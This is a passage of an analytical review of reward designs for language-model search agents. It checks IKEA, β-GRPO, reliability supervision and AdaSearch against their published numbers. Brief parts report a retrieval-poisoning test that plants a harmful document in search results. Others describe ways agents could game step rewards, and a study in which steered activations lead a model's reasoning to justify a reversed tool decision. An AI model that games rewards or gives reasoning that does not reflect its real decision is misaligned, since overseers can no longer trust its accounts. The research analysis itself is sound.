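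The reward helps explain why the other agents keep searching on easy questions. The developers also trained a 3B instruct model by reinforcement learning without a search engine, and it answered 61.4% of the easy questions correctly. At that accuracy, answering from memory would earn an average of 0.98 under IKEA's reward, while searching once and matching the IKEA agent's 70.4% accuracy would earn 1.00. For the 7B base model, the averages are 1.03 and 1.02 respectively. Skipping search would therefore make almost no difference to the average reward on easy questions. This is partly because a question counts as easy if the model answers it correctly just once in several attempts. An agent that could identify the questions it reliably knows would still gain 0.2 on each by skipping a search.

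An agent that searches every time no longer generates the examples it would need to learn when not to search. The IKEA paper reports that search counts first rose and then fell during training, which is consistent with an agent learning that searching is useful and then cutting repeated searches. Such an agent could easily settle on one search per question before it learns when to skip searching altogether.

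All four agents beat the team's Search-R1 baselines on average accuracy, and the three whose search counts can be compared also search less. The 3B instruct agent makes 1.07 searches per question and scores 48.4%, compared with 1.64 searches and 45.9% for Search-R1. The 7B instruct agent makes 0.91 searches and scores 50.1%, compared with 1.85 searches and 45.0%. An agent could achieve reductions this large without recognizing its knowledge boundary, by searching once instead of twice on every question.

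### Removing parts of the reward

To see what the boundary reward contributes, the developers retrained the 3B instruct agent with parts of it missing. They also trained it on only easy or only hard questions. This table averages their results over the four benchmarks:

| Version | Exact match, easy | Exact match, hard | Searches, easy | Searches, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IKEA | 70.4 | 26.5 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
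| No boundary reward | 67.7 | 29.4 | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| No reward for searching when wrong (r₋) | 65.7 | 25.8 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Trained on easy questions only | 66.6 | 19.9 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Trained on hard questions only | 63.0 | 29.4 | 1.41 | 1.47 |

Two of the hard-question scores here are corrected. The published exact match is 0.21 on hard 2WikiMultiHopQA questions for the version without r₋, and 0.35 on hard PopQA questions for the version trained on hard questions. Every other score is a percentage in double digits, so these two look like fractions that were not multiplied by 100. Neither is possible as a percentage of 512 questions, since one right answer would be 0.20% and two would be 0.39%. Read as 21% and 35%, they are close to the full agent's 20.7% and 33.6% on the same questions.

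The printed overall averages, 43.17% without r₋ and 41.89% with hard questions only, include the uncorrected entries. The corrected averages would be about 45.8% and 46.2%, which are about 2.6 and 4.3 points higher, so the printed ones make IKEA's design choices look more important than they were. This is an inference from the numbers. The developers do not seem to have published a corrected version, and *SearchAtlas*, a September 2026 analysis of search agents, still cites the original preprint.

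Without any boundary reward, the agent scores 48.56% overall with 1.86 searches per question, compared with 48.41% and 1.07 searches for the full version. The boundary reward cuts searches by about 42% but does not raise accuracy, so IKEA's lead over Search-R1 must come from something else, such as the training questions or the prompt. The prompt alone doesn't do much to limit searching, because the version without a boundary reward searches more than Search-R1 despite the prompt's advice that zero searches are preferable.

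Although the averages are equal, the agent with the boundary reward does 2.6 points better on easy questions and 2.9 points worse on hard ones. The worst losses are on hard multi-hop questions, where accuracy falls from 25.6% to 20.1% on HotpotQA and from 25.2% to 20.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The agent also searches less on these questions, with the number of searches falling from 2.12 to 1.13 on HotpotQA and from 2.48 to 1.21 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. One would expect this from a reward that penalizes every search, including the second and third ones that multi-hop questions need. Each version was trained only once, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

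On easy 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, by contrast, accuracy rises from 53.3% to 59.4% as searches fall from 2.40 to 1.15. Retrieval seems to lower accuracy on these questions. Even the untrained 3B model got 51% of them right from memory and only 40% when it had to rely on retrieved passages.

### What the consolation reward does

The IKEA paper reports that the average search count drops to 0.89 without r₋, but the eight figures behind that average give a mean of 0.76. Accuracy also drops, by about 2.6 points after the correction. The paper's explanation is that the agent comes to rely on memory even for questions that require outside knowledge.

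Removing r₋, however, hurts accuracy mainly on easy questions, where searches fall by almost half and accuracy drops by 4.6 points. Many of the searches the agent gave up on these "easy" questions were evidently worth making. On hard questions, it searches nearly as often as the full version, 0.97 times against 1.10, and loses less than a point of accuracy.

Oddly, this version is much better than the full one at telling easy and hard questions apart. It averages 0.56 searches on easy questions and 0.97 on hard ones, while full IKEA averages about one on both. The consolation reward seems mainly to make searching the safer choice. One search guarantees a reward of at least 0.05, lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.2, and often improves the answer. An agent that always searches for this reason will be more accurate, but its decision to search carries almost no information about what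 it knows.

### The mix of questions sets the level of searching

The mix of easy and hard training questions also affects how often the agent searches. An agent trained only on easy questions averages 0.27 searches on easy test questions and 0.72 on hard ones, where its accuracy falls to 19.9%. An agent trained only on hard questions averages about 1.4 searches even on easy ones. The gap is wider on easy 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, where the first agent averages 0.16 searches and the second 2.08. The second agent is also ten points less accurate on those questions.

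The agent appears to learn a general level of searching that suits its training set. It also adjusts that level somewhat for each question, since the agent trained on easy questions still searches more on hard ones. If agents had learned to distinguish cleanly between what they know and what they don't, the mix of easy and hard training questions would matter much less. An agent would not search for answers it knew, however many hard questions it had practiced on.

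Of the three training mixes the developers tried, the equal mix of easy and hard questions has the best average accuracy, and they take these results as support for it. But half of their test questions are also easy, so the test favors an agent suited to that proportion. After the correction, the agent trained on hard questions scores about three points higher than full IKEA on the hard half. It might be better for users who mostly ask obscure questions, though it would search more.

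### A second team retrains IKEA

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, retrained IKEA as a baseline for their own method. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and tested on seven full benchmarks, without balancing easy and hard questions. With the original training settings, such as learning rate and number of steps, the retrained agent made 1.06 searches per question, almost exactly the original figure. It skipped search on only 8% of the questions it could have answered from memory, and its exact-match score was 32.3%.

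Lin and colleagues concluded that these settings leave IKEA undertrained. With a higher learning rate and longer training, the agent averaged 0.88 searches per question, skipped search on more than half of the questions it knew, and scored 35.3%. So searching once on every question may be partly a stage of training, rather than what this reward always leads to. Search-R1, which they also trained, scored 38.1% with 1.64 searches per question. Search-R1 also scored higher with a Llama model of similar size, at 40.7% compared with 37.5% for IKEA.

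This reverses the original result, in which IKEA was more accurate than Search-R1. In their retrained version, Lin and colleagues set r₊ to 0.2 instead of 0.6, used a different prompt, and counted a question as easy only if at least half of the sampled answers were right. The share of easy test questions probably matters too. If only a quarter of the questions in the original ablation had been easy, full IKEA would have scored about a point and a half below the version without a boundary reward, based on the ablation's own figures.

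Their experiments also provide a rough second test of the consolation reward. One of their other baselines subtracts 0.05 per search from the reward for a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong one, which makes it similar to IKEA without r₋. This baseline skipped search more often than IKEA, and 36% of the answers it gave without searching were right, compared with 45% for IKEA. The difference in how often they searched was much larger on questions that nobody can answer from memory, such as ones about the unknown. IKEA searched on 97% of these and the baseline on 43%.

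Most of this difference seems to come from extra caution rather than better judgment. Balanced accuracy, which averages how often an agent correctly chooses whether to search on questions it knows and on questions it doesn't, was 70.3% for IKEA and 69.7% for the simpler baseline. The gap was larger with the Llama model, 73.7% against 70.2%, so the consolation reward may help some models decide a little better when to search.

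Even the retuned Qwen agent was right on only 45% of the questions it chose not to look up. The break-even formula suggests why training did not correct this. If r₊ is 0.2, r₋ is 0.05, the limit is three searches, and searching leads to a right answer 38% of the time, as it did for Search-R1, then answering from memory gets a higher expected reward once it is right about 39% of the time. The agent was above that threshold.

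## β-GRPO and reliability supervision: reading confidence from the model's own output

R1-Searcher++ and IKEA evaluate a search by the outcome of the whole rollout. The probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens it writes are a more direct sign of its uncertainty. For example, a model that is unsure which name is correct spreads the probability over several names instead of giving nearly all of it to one. β-GRPO uses the token probabilities in the agent's search queries, and a newer method, metacognitive reliability supervision, uses those in the conclusions the agent draws.

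### β-GRPO: a confidence threshold for search queries

Wu and colleagues introduced β-GRPO in May 2025 in *Search Wisely*, the paper that measured over-search and under-search in Search-R1. The method looks at every token in a rollout's search queries, including the markers that open and close each query. The lowest probability among all these tokens is the rollout's confidence. The reward is

1 if the answer is right and the rollout either made no search or has a confidence above β

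0 otherwise

In the main setting, β is 0.4, so a correct answer gets zero reward, the same as a wrong one, if even one query token had a probability of 0.35. If all five rollouts in a group are correct but one misses the threshold, that rollout gets an advantage of −2 and the other four get +0.5.

The idea for β-GRPO came from an experiment on four versions of Search-R1 with 3 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and compared the answers whose search queries the model generated with the most and least confidence. Over four multi-hop benchmarks, the high-confidence answers scored higher in ten of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other six. Most of the differences were between one and four percentage points. The largest was on Bamboogle, 12.5% against 6.3%. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so any score on the full set must be a multiple of 0.8%. These scores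 are not, but they would fit a subset of 16 questions, where the difference is one right answer.

Taking the minimum token probability as confidence means that each additional search raises the risk of losing the reward. Suppose each query has ten tokens and each token independently has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold. One query then passes about 60% of the time, and two queries both pass only 36% of the time. If one search leads to a right answer 80% of the time, the agent earns 0.48 on average, which is less than the 0.5 it would earn by answering from memory and being right half the time. Training can remove this penalty by making query wording more predictable, which need not teach the agent anything about what it knows.

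### Does a confident query mean a known answer?

A query's probability depends heavily on how many ways it could be phrased. If "Donker Mag artist" and "who made Donker Mag" are equally natural, each may get a probability below 0.4 at the point where they diverge, even if the model is certain that it needs to search. A query that copies the question word for word is much more predictable. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about which country the football club Sul América is in. The β-GRPO agent searches for the question almost exactly as written, with a confidence of 0.99, and answers Brazil. The comparison agent, trained without the threshold, reasoned without searching that the club was probably Brazilian, though it never committed to an answer, so the β-GRPO agent's confident query may well have been an over-search.

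Some queries do contain a guess, and their probabilities could be informative, but the agent may have already made the guess in its earlier reasoning. In an example from *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find the birthplace of the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas*. Its searches do not turn up the film, but they do return a page about a director named Ralph Pappier. The agent concludes that he directed the film and searches for his birthplace. His name is already in the agent's reasoning, so it is easy to repeat and would probably have a high probability in the query. Any doubt would have shown up in the earlier reasoning, which β-GRPO does not use.

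The marker that opens a query is more relevant, because its probability reflects how likely the model was to search at all. But a threshold on that probability rewards the agent for following its existing habits. If the agent would search only 30% of the time at some point in a rollout, the marker's probability is below the 0.4 threshold and searches there earn no reward, however much they help. At 90%, the marker passes even when the model could answer without searching. This may explain why Wu and colleagues found that a model without search training didn't learn to search well under this reward, which led them to start from a trained Search-R1 model.

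Under the earlier decision rule, whether to search depends on both s, the chance of being right after a search, and m, the chance of being right from memory. The comparison of confident and unconfident queries measured how confidence relates to s. The model's confidence in a query may therefore help predict s, but it provides little information about m.

### How Wu and colleagues count unnecessary and missing searches

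In the over-search test mentioned earlier, the agent answers each of its search queries from memory. To prompt this, Wu and colleagues replace the query with a sentence saying that the agent will answer from its own knowledge. If another model, QwQ-32B, judges the answer from memory equivalent to the one the agent gave after searching, the step counts as over-search.

This test counts a search as needless if the model gives the same answer with and without it, even when that answer is wrong. By this measure, Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its search steps and R1-Searcher 20.2%, but these may include steps where the model's memory was wrong.

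When the agent answers a sub-question without searching, GPT-4o answers it too, and a mismatch counts as under-search. This happened in 63% of R1-Searcher's steps without a search, nearly twice the rate for Search-R1. Any mistakes by GPT-4o add to these rates.

In their later HiPRAG paper, Wu and colleagues call the over-search test "brittle" because the added sentence can clash with the agent's own reasoning. They instead ask the query as a standalone question. On this test, agents trained without their new bonus over-searched in only 3.8% to 8.4% of search steps. These rates shouldn't be compared directly with those from the earlier test, because the tests, agents and output format all differed.

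### What β-GRPO changes

Wu and colleagues trained the 3B Search-R1 model for another 200 steps, once with the ordinary outcome reward and once with the threshold. The ordinary reward barely raised average exact match over seven benchmarks, from 0.303 to 0.309. Training with the threshold raised it to 0.344, and scores rose on every benchmark.

With the threshold, the over-search rate fell only slightly, from 21.10% to 19.89%, while the under-search rate fell from 42.04% to 34.71%. The agent therefore improved mainly by making fewer mistakes in the steps where it relies on memory, even though the threshold does not apply to those steps. It might be leaving harder sub-questions to the search engine, or it might reason better after more stable training.

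Average exact match varied little with β. It was 0.341 with β at 0.2, 0.344 at 0.4 and 0.336 at 0.6. This fits the idea that the reward mostly makes queries more predictable in general. If the threshold separated what the model knows from what it doesn't, the results would probably depend more on its value.

Results differ on whether β-GRPO searches less than Search-R1. The HiPRAG paper reports an average of 2.15 searches per question for a 3B β-GRPO agent and 2.45 for Search-R1. (The β-GRPO figures for the seven benchmarks average 1.95, not 2.15, while the other agents' averages are correct.) But Sun and colleagues, who retrained both methods with a 7B model, found that β-GRPO searched more, 1.83 times per question against 1.53. The accuracy gain also looks smaller in the HiPRAG paper, where β-GRPO scored 62.1% by cover exact match and Search-R1 scored 61.2% when both agents used the same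 step-by-step format.

### From uncertainty to estimated reliability

Sun and colleagues read the model's confidence in a more sensible place. In their method, metacognitive reliability supervision, the agent ends each step with a short conclusion, such as the name of a film's director. The uncertainty of a conclusion is the average negative log-probability of its T tokens:

U = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T

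If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, U is about 0.11. At 0.5 per token, it is about 0.69.

These numbers do not measure how often a model is right, so Sun and colleagues fit a curve for each model before training. They collect 50,000 points at which an agent searched, each from a different question, and remove the retrieved passages. The model writes 32 conclusions at each point, and another language model, Qwen3.7-Flash, marks them against a reference answer. The curve, f, gives the average accuracy at each level of uncertainty, U. If conclusions with U near 0.2 are right 70% of the time, then f(0.2) is about 0.7. The method needs reference answers to fit the curve, but then estimates each step's reliability without them.

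During training, the current model writes fresh conclusions for each step of a rollout. The method averages their uncertainty and reads the reliability, R, from the curve. For a step without a search, it does this once. For a search step, it does it twice, with the same reasoning and query but with and without the passages that the search returned. Each step gets a score:

R − b for a step without a search

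R with the passages − R without them for a step with a search

where b is the reliability that the curve gives at the model's average uncertainty over the 50,000 points. The total reward for a rollout is

0.8 × (answer right) + 0.2 × (format right) + 0.2 × (average step score)

with 1 for a right answer or a correct format and 0 otherwise.

If b is 0.5, a step from memory with a reliability of 0.8 scores +0.3, and a search that raises reliability from 0.3 to 0.75 scores +0.45. A search that raises it from 0.9 to 0.92 scores only +0.02, while skipping that search would have scored +0.4. An average step score of 0.3 adds only 0.06 to the reward. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the step scores largely decide what the model learns, as IKEA's consolation reward does. They also largely decide it when every answer is right.

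### When the step scores favor searching

Let R be the reliability of memory at some step and E the reliability after a search. Skipping the search scores R − b and searching scores E − R, so the step scores favor memory when

R > (E + b) ÷ 2

When b is 0.5 and an excellent search engine brings E to 0.9, the agent scores better by answering from memory if its reliability without searching is above 0.7. This is equivalent to a search penalty of 0.2, far more than most users would want. If the search engine is poor and E is 0.3, the threshold is 0.4, so an agent with a reliability of 0.35 scores better by searching, even though searching makes it slightly less reliable. The answer reward works against both distortions in groups that mix right and wrong answers.

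Averaging over steps could also let an agent raise its score by adding steps with obvious conclusions, such as a restatement of the question, which it can write with almost no uncertainty.

### Accuracy and search counts

The 7B agent averages 69.3% by cover exact match over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG, the strongest baseline. Sun and colleagues say they retrained all the baselines in the same code, but all 63 baseline scores in their accuracy table (nine methods on seven benchmarks) are identical to those in the HiPRAG paper. The baselines' accuracy figures therefore seem to come from the earlier paper and their search counts from the retrained agents, so it is unclear whether a baseline's accuracy and search count come from the same agent.

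The ablations avoid this problem because they compare versions of the new method with each other. They use a 3B model:

| Version | Cover exact match, % |
|---|---|
| Answer and format rewards only | 61.2 |
| Scores for steps without a search only | 63.4 |
| Scores for search steps only | 62.3 |
| Both scores, with plain probability in place of the curve | 61.9 |
| Both scores, with the curve | 65.9 |

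Most of the gain comes from the curve. Without it, reliability is just the typical probability of a token, and the step scores add only 0.7 points instead of 4.7. So the model's confidence was of little use as a reward until reference answers were used to measure how often the model was right at each level of confidence.

The agent averages 1.64 searches per question, fewer than HiPRAG's 1.76. That is still more than the two agents trained mainly on outcomes in the same comparison, Search-R1 with 1.53 and R1-Searcher with 1.41. The distribution of searches is more interesting than the total:

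| Agent | Single-hop questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability supervision | 1.19 | 2.23 |
| HiPRAG | 1.51 | 2.09 |
| Search-R1 | 1.30 | 1.83 |

The agent searches less than Search-R1 when one fact is enough and more when it has to combine several. This looks like better allocation, but the agent may only have learned to search once per fact. It averages more than one search on single-hop questions, so there is no evidence here that it often answers them from memory.

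### Does searching rise with uncertainty?

Sun and colleagues grouped individual steps by how uncertain the model was without new evidence. Their agent searched less often than HiPRAG when uncertainty was low, and both agents searched often when it was high. Their agent's searches also raised estimated reliability more than HiPRAG's did, especially at high uncertainty.

R1-Searcher++ lacks this kind of evidence, as its search counts fell about equally for right and wrong answers. The evidence here shows that the agent's decisions follow its uncertainty. But the reward trained the agent on this same measure of uncertainty, so the test can't show that the measure identifies what the model knows.

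In a more direct test, Sun and colleagues took 10,000 search steps from the trained agent and had GPT-5.6 Luna judge fresh conclusions written with and without the retrieved passages. Higher estimated reliability went with higher judged accuracy, and larger gains in reliability went with larger gains in accuracy. The fixed curve describes the model before training, so it would overstate reliability if reinforcement learning made the model surer of everything it writes. The test suggests that the curve at least still ranks conclusions correctly after training. However, the agent searched in all 10,000 steps, so the test doesn't cover the most dangerous steps, where the agent is confident enough not to search.

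### How well search agents signal their own uncertainty

The best direct comparison of uncertainty signals in search agents comes from Liu and colleagues, whose main method trains agents to say "I don't know". They tested three signals on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multi-hop questions:

- **Token probability** is the average log-probability of the model's output.
- **Expressed certainty** is the ratio of confident phrases such as "definitely" to doubtful ones such as "not sure" in its reasoning.
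- **Self-reflection** means asking the model to check its own reasoning for mistakes.

For token probability and expressed certainty, Liu and colleagues replaced the least certain 20%, 30% or 50% of answers with "I don't know". (Ties probably explain why the actual shares for expressed certainty differ.) For self-reflection, they replaced every answer that the model flagged. All figures in the table are percentages:

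| Signal | Answers replaced | Right, of all questions | Right, of answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 20.0 | 36.7 | 45.8 |
| Token probability | 30.0 | 34.1 | 48.7 |
| Token probability | 50.0 | 27.5 | 54.8 |
| Expressed certainty | 0.0 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Expressed certainty | 27.6 | 28.6 | 39.6 |
| Expressed certainty | 38.2 | 26.0 | 43.1 |
| Self-reflection | 68.8 | 17.5 | 56.2 |

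Liu and colleagues conclude that these signals reduce accuracy too much for what they gain. They say this is because a search agent's success depends on what the search engine returns, which the model's own uncertainty does not capture well. But some loss is unavoidable, since replacing answers can only lower the share of all questions answered correctly. Comparing which answers each signal removes would be more informative.

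Accuracy was 40.4% with no answers replaced. If all three tests began from the same answers, the less certain half by token probability was right about 26% of the time and the more certain half about 55%. Token probability is therefore a real but weak signal of correctness, since almost half of the confident answers were wrong. Expressed certainty was useless when 27.6% of answers were replaced, because the discarded answers were right about 43% of the time, slightly more often than average. Self-reflection rejected more than two-thirds of all answers, and the rest were hardly more accurate than the more certain half by token probability.

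The poor result for expressed certainty agrees with *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a random right answer as more certain than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Retrieved passages can distort these signals further. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) examined cases where added documents turned a right answer into a wrong one. Uncertainty should rise in such cases, but predictive entropy, which also comes from the probabilities of the model's answers, fell in all nine settings. Under reliability supervision, a search that misled the model this way could therefore earn a positive step score.

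*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in the confidence that models state as a number. It compared a 3B model without search, the same model prompted to search, and a version trained with Search-R1's method. On the Natural Questions items that all three got wrong, average confidence was 0.879 without search, 0.901 with prompted search and 0.948 after training. Code execution had the opposite effect on math problems, where the trained agent was less confident in its wrong answers than the model without tools. Search may not always inflate confidence, though. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, cites work in which search improved calibration on general questions, and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

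### Confident errors

Even a good measure of uncertainty misses wrong answers to which the model gives high confidence. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study "self-consistent errors", in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They generate the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and count an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing.

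Token probability is almost no help in detecting self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. With Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC for these errors was 0.46 on science questions and 0.54 on trivia, compared with 0.66 and 0.71 for errors that varied between samples. Measuring how much the samples disagree works very well on varying errors, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.91, but does slightly worse than chance on self-consistent ones, where the samples agree.

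Fitting a curve to reference answers does not solve this. Suppose a model is equally confident about 100 questions, but always gets 85 right and the other 15 wrong. The curve assigns 0.85 to every question, which is correct only for the group as a whole. With b at 0.5, skipping the search scores +0.35 even on the 15 questions the model always gets wrong from memory. A search that replaces a confident wrong conclusion with an equally confident right one scores zero, because the estimated reliability has not changed.

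The answer reward can still correct this during training. If each rollout has a single step, searching and answering correctly earns 1.0 on one of those 15 questions, while the confident wrong answer earns 0.27. But the model can learn from this difference only if at least one rollout searches, which may rarely happen when the model is this confident. On new questions there is no answer reward, and the model's uncertainty doesn't distinguish the 15 from the 85. β-GRPO has the same weakness because it never checks confidence in an answer from memory.

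Larger models may not fix this either. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Varying errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger share of the remaining mistakes therefore can't be detected from uncertainty. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which tested newer models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also found that stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from hallucinated ones.

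A second model can help, because different models tend to be confidently wrong about different things. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues also trained a small classifier to spot errors from Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier reached AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.77 on self-consistent errors when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Adding a second model's activations raised these to 0.82 and 0.87. A search agent could use a check like this before skipping a search, but it would require running another model.

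## AdaSearch: training the decision to search separately from the answer

Before answering, an AdaSearch agent reasons about whether its memory is sufficient and ends with "yes" or "no". It gets access to the search engine only after a "no". Lin and colleagues released the method in December 2025 and also retrained IKEA for comparison.

### The objection to counting searches

Suppose two rollouts reach the right answer, one with a single search and the other with three. A penalty on each search gives the first rollout a higher reward, and GRPO then makes everything in it more likely. But the agent may have searched less because it wrote a better query, recalled a fact or guessed. Lin and colleagues argue that the reward doesn't distinguish between these causes, so an agent can learn to search less without learning to recognize what it already knows.

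The results for their baseline with a fixed penalty per search fit this argument. When they raised the penalty from 0.05 to 0.25, the average number of searches fell from 0.77 to 0.67. The share of unsearched answers that were right stayed at about 36%, and overall accuracy fell from 33.2% to 32.1%. Asked which designer is famous for red-soled shoes, this baseline answered Alexander McQueen without searching. (It is Christian Louboutin, which the AdaSearch agent recalled from memory.)

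### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the model attempts each training question ten times under a prompt for answering from memory and five times under a prompt that offers a search engine. Both use the same outcome reward as Search-R1. GRPO computes advantages separately for the two prompts, which removes the usual pressure to search more because training never compares answers from memory with answers under the search prompt.

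The resulting model then answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half of these answers contain the reference answer, the question gets the label "yes", meaning known. Otherwise it gets "no".

In the second stage, the model responds to a third prompt by reasoning about whether its knowledge is sufficient and then writing "yes" or "no", without answering the question. The reward is 1 if the "yes" or "no" matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

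The trained agent writes its assessment. The software then starts again with the memory prompt or the search prompt, without passing on the reasoning behind the decision.

This design avoids some problems with the earlier rewards. The label depends on several attempts, so one lucky guess rarely decides it, and there is no small bonus for GRPO to enlarge. But the label doesn't reflect how accurate the agent is when it searches. If memory is right 55% of the time and searching 95%, the label is still "yes", although a search would raise accuracy by 40 percentage points. If memory is right 40% of the time and searching only 30%, the label is "no", and the agent learns to search even though this makes its answers worse.

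GRPO also learns nothing from a question when all five assessments in a group agree. If a model wrongly outputs "yes" 95% of the time, all five assessments will be "yes" in 77% of groups. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) identified this problem in a similar task, where an assistant must decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. Reinforcement learning barely improved the paper's reasoning model, partly because it got no signal from cases where the model was confidently wrong.

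### An F1 score for the decision to search

To measure self-knowledge, Lin and colleagues sort each test question into one of four cells:

| | Memory is enough | Memory is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skips search | hit | under-search |
| Agent searches | over-search | correct search |

If the agent skipped search, its own answer shows whether memory was enough. If it searched, it has to answer again from memory. The score combines two shares:

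precision = hits ÷ (hits + under-searches)

recall = hits ÷ (hits + over-searches)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of answers given without searching that are correct. Recall is the share of questions answerable from memory that the agent answered without searching. Searches the agent was right to make don't enter the formula.

A 7B Search-R1 model searched on every question, so 27.6% of questions counted as over-searches and 72.4% as correct searches, for an F1 of 0. A model trained without a search engine never searched, which was correct for 27.6% of questions and an under-search for the other 72.4%. The paper reports this model's F1 as 27.6, which is its accuracy, but the formula gives about 43. The paper makes the same error for every model that never searches.

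So an agent that always searches scores 0 and one that never searches scores 43, although neither makes any decision, because F1 favors skipping the search. The same bias shows in the penalty baseline, whose F1 rose from 47.3 to 48.7 under the heavier penalty even as its accuracy fell. Balanced accuracy, which Lin and colleagues added in a revised version, is fairer because it gives both agents 50%.

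Lucky guesses also distort both measures. When asked for Javier Alva Orlandini's occupation, the agent said it had no information about him, searched, and correctly answered "politician". When forced to answer from memory, it gave the same answer but described him as Mexican, although he is Peruvian. Lin and colleagues present this as a case of over-search, but the search looks reasonable.

### Better decisions at a small cost in accuracy

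Lin and colleagues trained 3B versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 on 8,192 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, half of them easy for the untrained model. The agents could search up to three times per question.

One baseline, here called the decision bonus, uses a single prompt for deciding and answering, and adds 0.5 to the reward whenever the model's choice of whether to search matches a knowledge label. The labels come from the untrained model.

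The table gives averages over seven benchmarks, with Qwen before each slash and Llama after it. The F1 scores for memory only are recalculated from the formula.

| Agent | Exact match, % | F1 | Balanced accuracy, % | Searches (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 23.1 / 29.6 | 36.2 / 44.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 38.1 / 40.7 | 0.1 / 2.1 | 50.0 / 50.4 | 1.64 |
| Penalty per search | 33.2 / 36.2 | 47.3 / 53.4 | 69.7 / 70.2 | 0.77 |
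| IKEA | 35.3 / 37.5 | 47.7 / 57.0 | 70.3 / 73.7 | 0.88 |
| Decision bonus | 34.1 / 36.6 | 51.3 / 55.8 | 74.0 / 73.5 | 1.00 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 / 39.0 | 54.0 / 60.6 | 76.3 / 76.9 | 1.08 |

With both models, AdaSearch makes the best decisions about when to search. With Qwen, it searches 34% less than Search-R1 and takes 20% less time per question, even with the extra assessment, but it is about two points less accurate. Its accuracy lead over IKEA nearly disappeared when Lin and colleagues sampled answers at random instead of taking the most likely ones. Qwen's average over three runs was then 35.2% with AdaSearch and 35.0% with IKEA. AdaSearch still led in F1, at 53.6 against 47.9.

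Searching less can also be safer. In a test that planted a harmful document at the top of the first search results, the attack succeeded 76.7% of the time against AdaSearch and 91.7% against Search-R1.

The weak point is precision, as only 45.1% of the answers the Qwen agent gave without searching were right, about the same as for IKEA. Lin and colleagues also tried stricter labels, under which a question counted as known only if at least 90% of the sampled answers were right. An agent that could recognize such questions should rarely get them wrong, but precision rose only to 55.9%.

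Part of this gap comes from scoring, since the benchmarks require an exact match and the labels don't. The training questions probably matter more, because half of them were easy, while the memory-only Qwen model could answer fewer than a quarter of the test questions. The labels also come from questions that the model had just practiced in the first stage, so it may remember them unusually well. An agent trained on this mix would learn to say "yes" too often. Mendi and Bent saw a similar effect in one of their training methods, which lost accuracy only when cases that called for speaking up were more common in training than in use.

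The stricter labels gave the best accuracy of any threshold, 36.8%, with only 12% more searches. But F1 fell to 46.2 because recall dropped from 68.8% to 41.0%. The agent trained on the stricter labels is probably still the better choice for someone who mainly wants right answers, despite its lower F1.

### Separate stages against joint training

Lin and colleagues also built a joint version, which trains the model to answer from memory, answer with search and decide whether to search, all in the same training step. The label for each decision comes from the model's current attempts to answer from memory. The joint version had lower accuracy and F1 than the two-stage version with both models.

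This is a bit surprising. Fresh labels should help, because the knowledge boundary moves during training. In one run by Tang and colleagues, the share of questions that the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Lin and colleagues suspect that outdated labels hurt the decision-bonus baseline. Perhaps the decision to search is easier to learn once the model's knowledge has settled, because the right decision for each question then stops changing.

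The joint version still uses separate prompts for deciding and answering, so this ablation tests only whether the two should be trained at different times. Comparing AdaSearch with the decision bonus comes closer to testing the effect of separate prompts, but the decision bonus also uses older labels. With Qwen, the decision bonus's balanced accuracy is 2.3 points below AdaSearch's and 4.3 above the penalty baseline's, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from having a knowledge label at all.

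### Is an explicit decision easier to inspect?

Lin and colleagues argue that written reasoning lets users see why an agent did or didn't search. They had two language models judge 500 attempts at Natural Questions. An attempt passed if it contained explicit reasoning about the agent's own knowledge and a clear verdict on whether that knowledge was sufficient. The two judges' pass rates were 44% and 48% for AdaSearch, 36% and 41% for the decision bonus, and about 7% for Search-R1. AdaSearch's prompt requires this assessment, so a pass rate below half is rather low.

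An explicit assessment can help diagnose a mistake. When asked who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*, the agent "remembered" that it was Mrs. Wilkie Collins, confirmed this to itself and decided that it could answer. The author was Mary Elizabeth Braddon. A reader who knows this can see that a false memory caused the error, but the reasoning looks much like the agent's correct reasoning about Louboutin to anyone who doesn't.

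The judges also didn't test whether the reasoning influenced the decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two reasoning models to predict whether they would call a tool. The classifiers reached AUROCs above 0.9 before the models had written any reasoning. Changing the activations could reverse the models' decisions, and their reasoning then often justified the new choice. For example, one model whose only tool was a volume control correctly declined a request to play a song. After its activations were changed, its reasoning ended in a decision to set the volume to 100.

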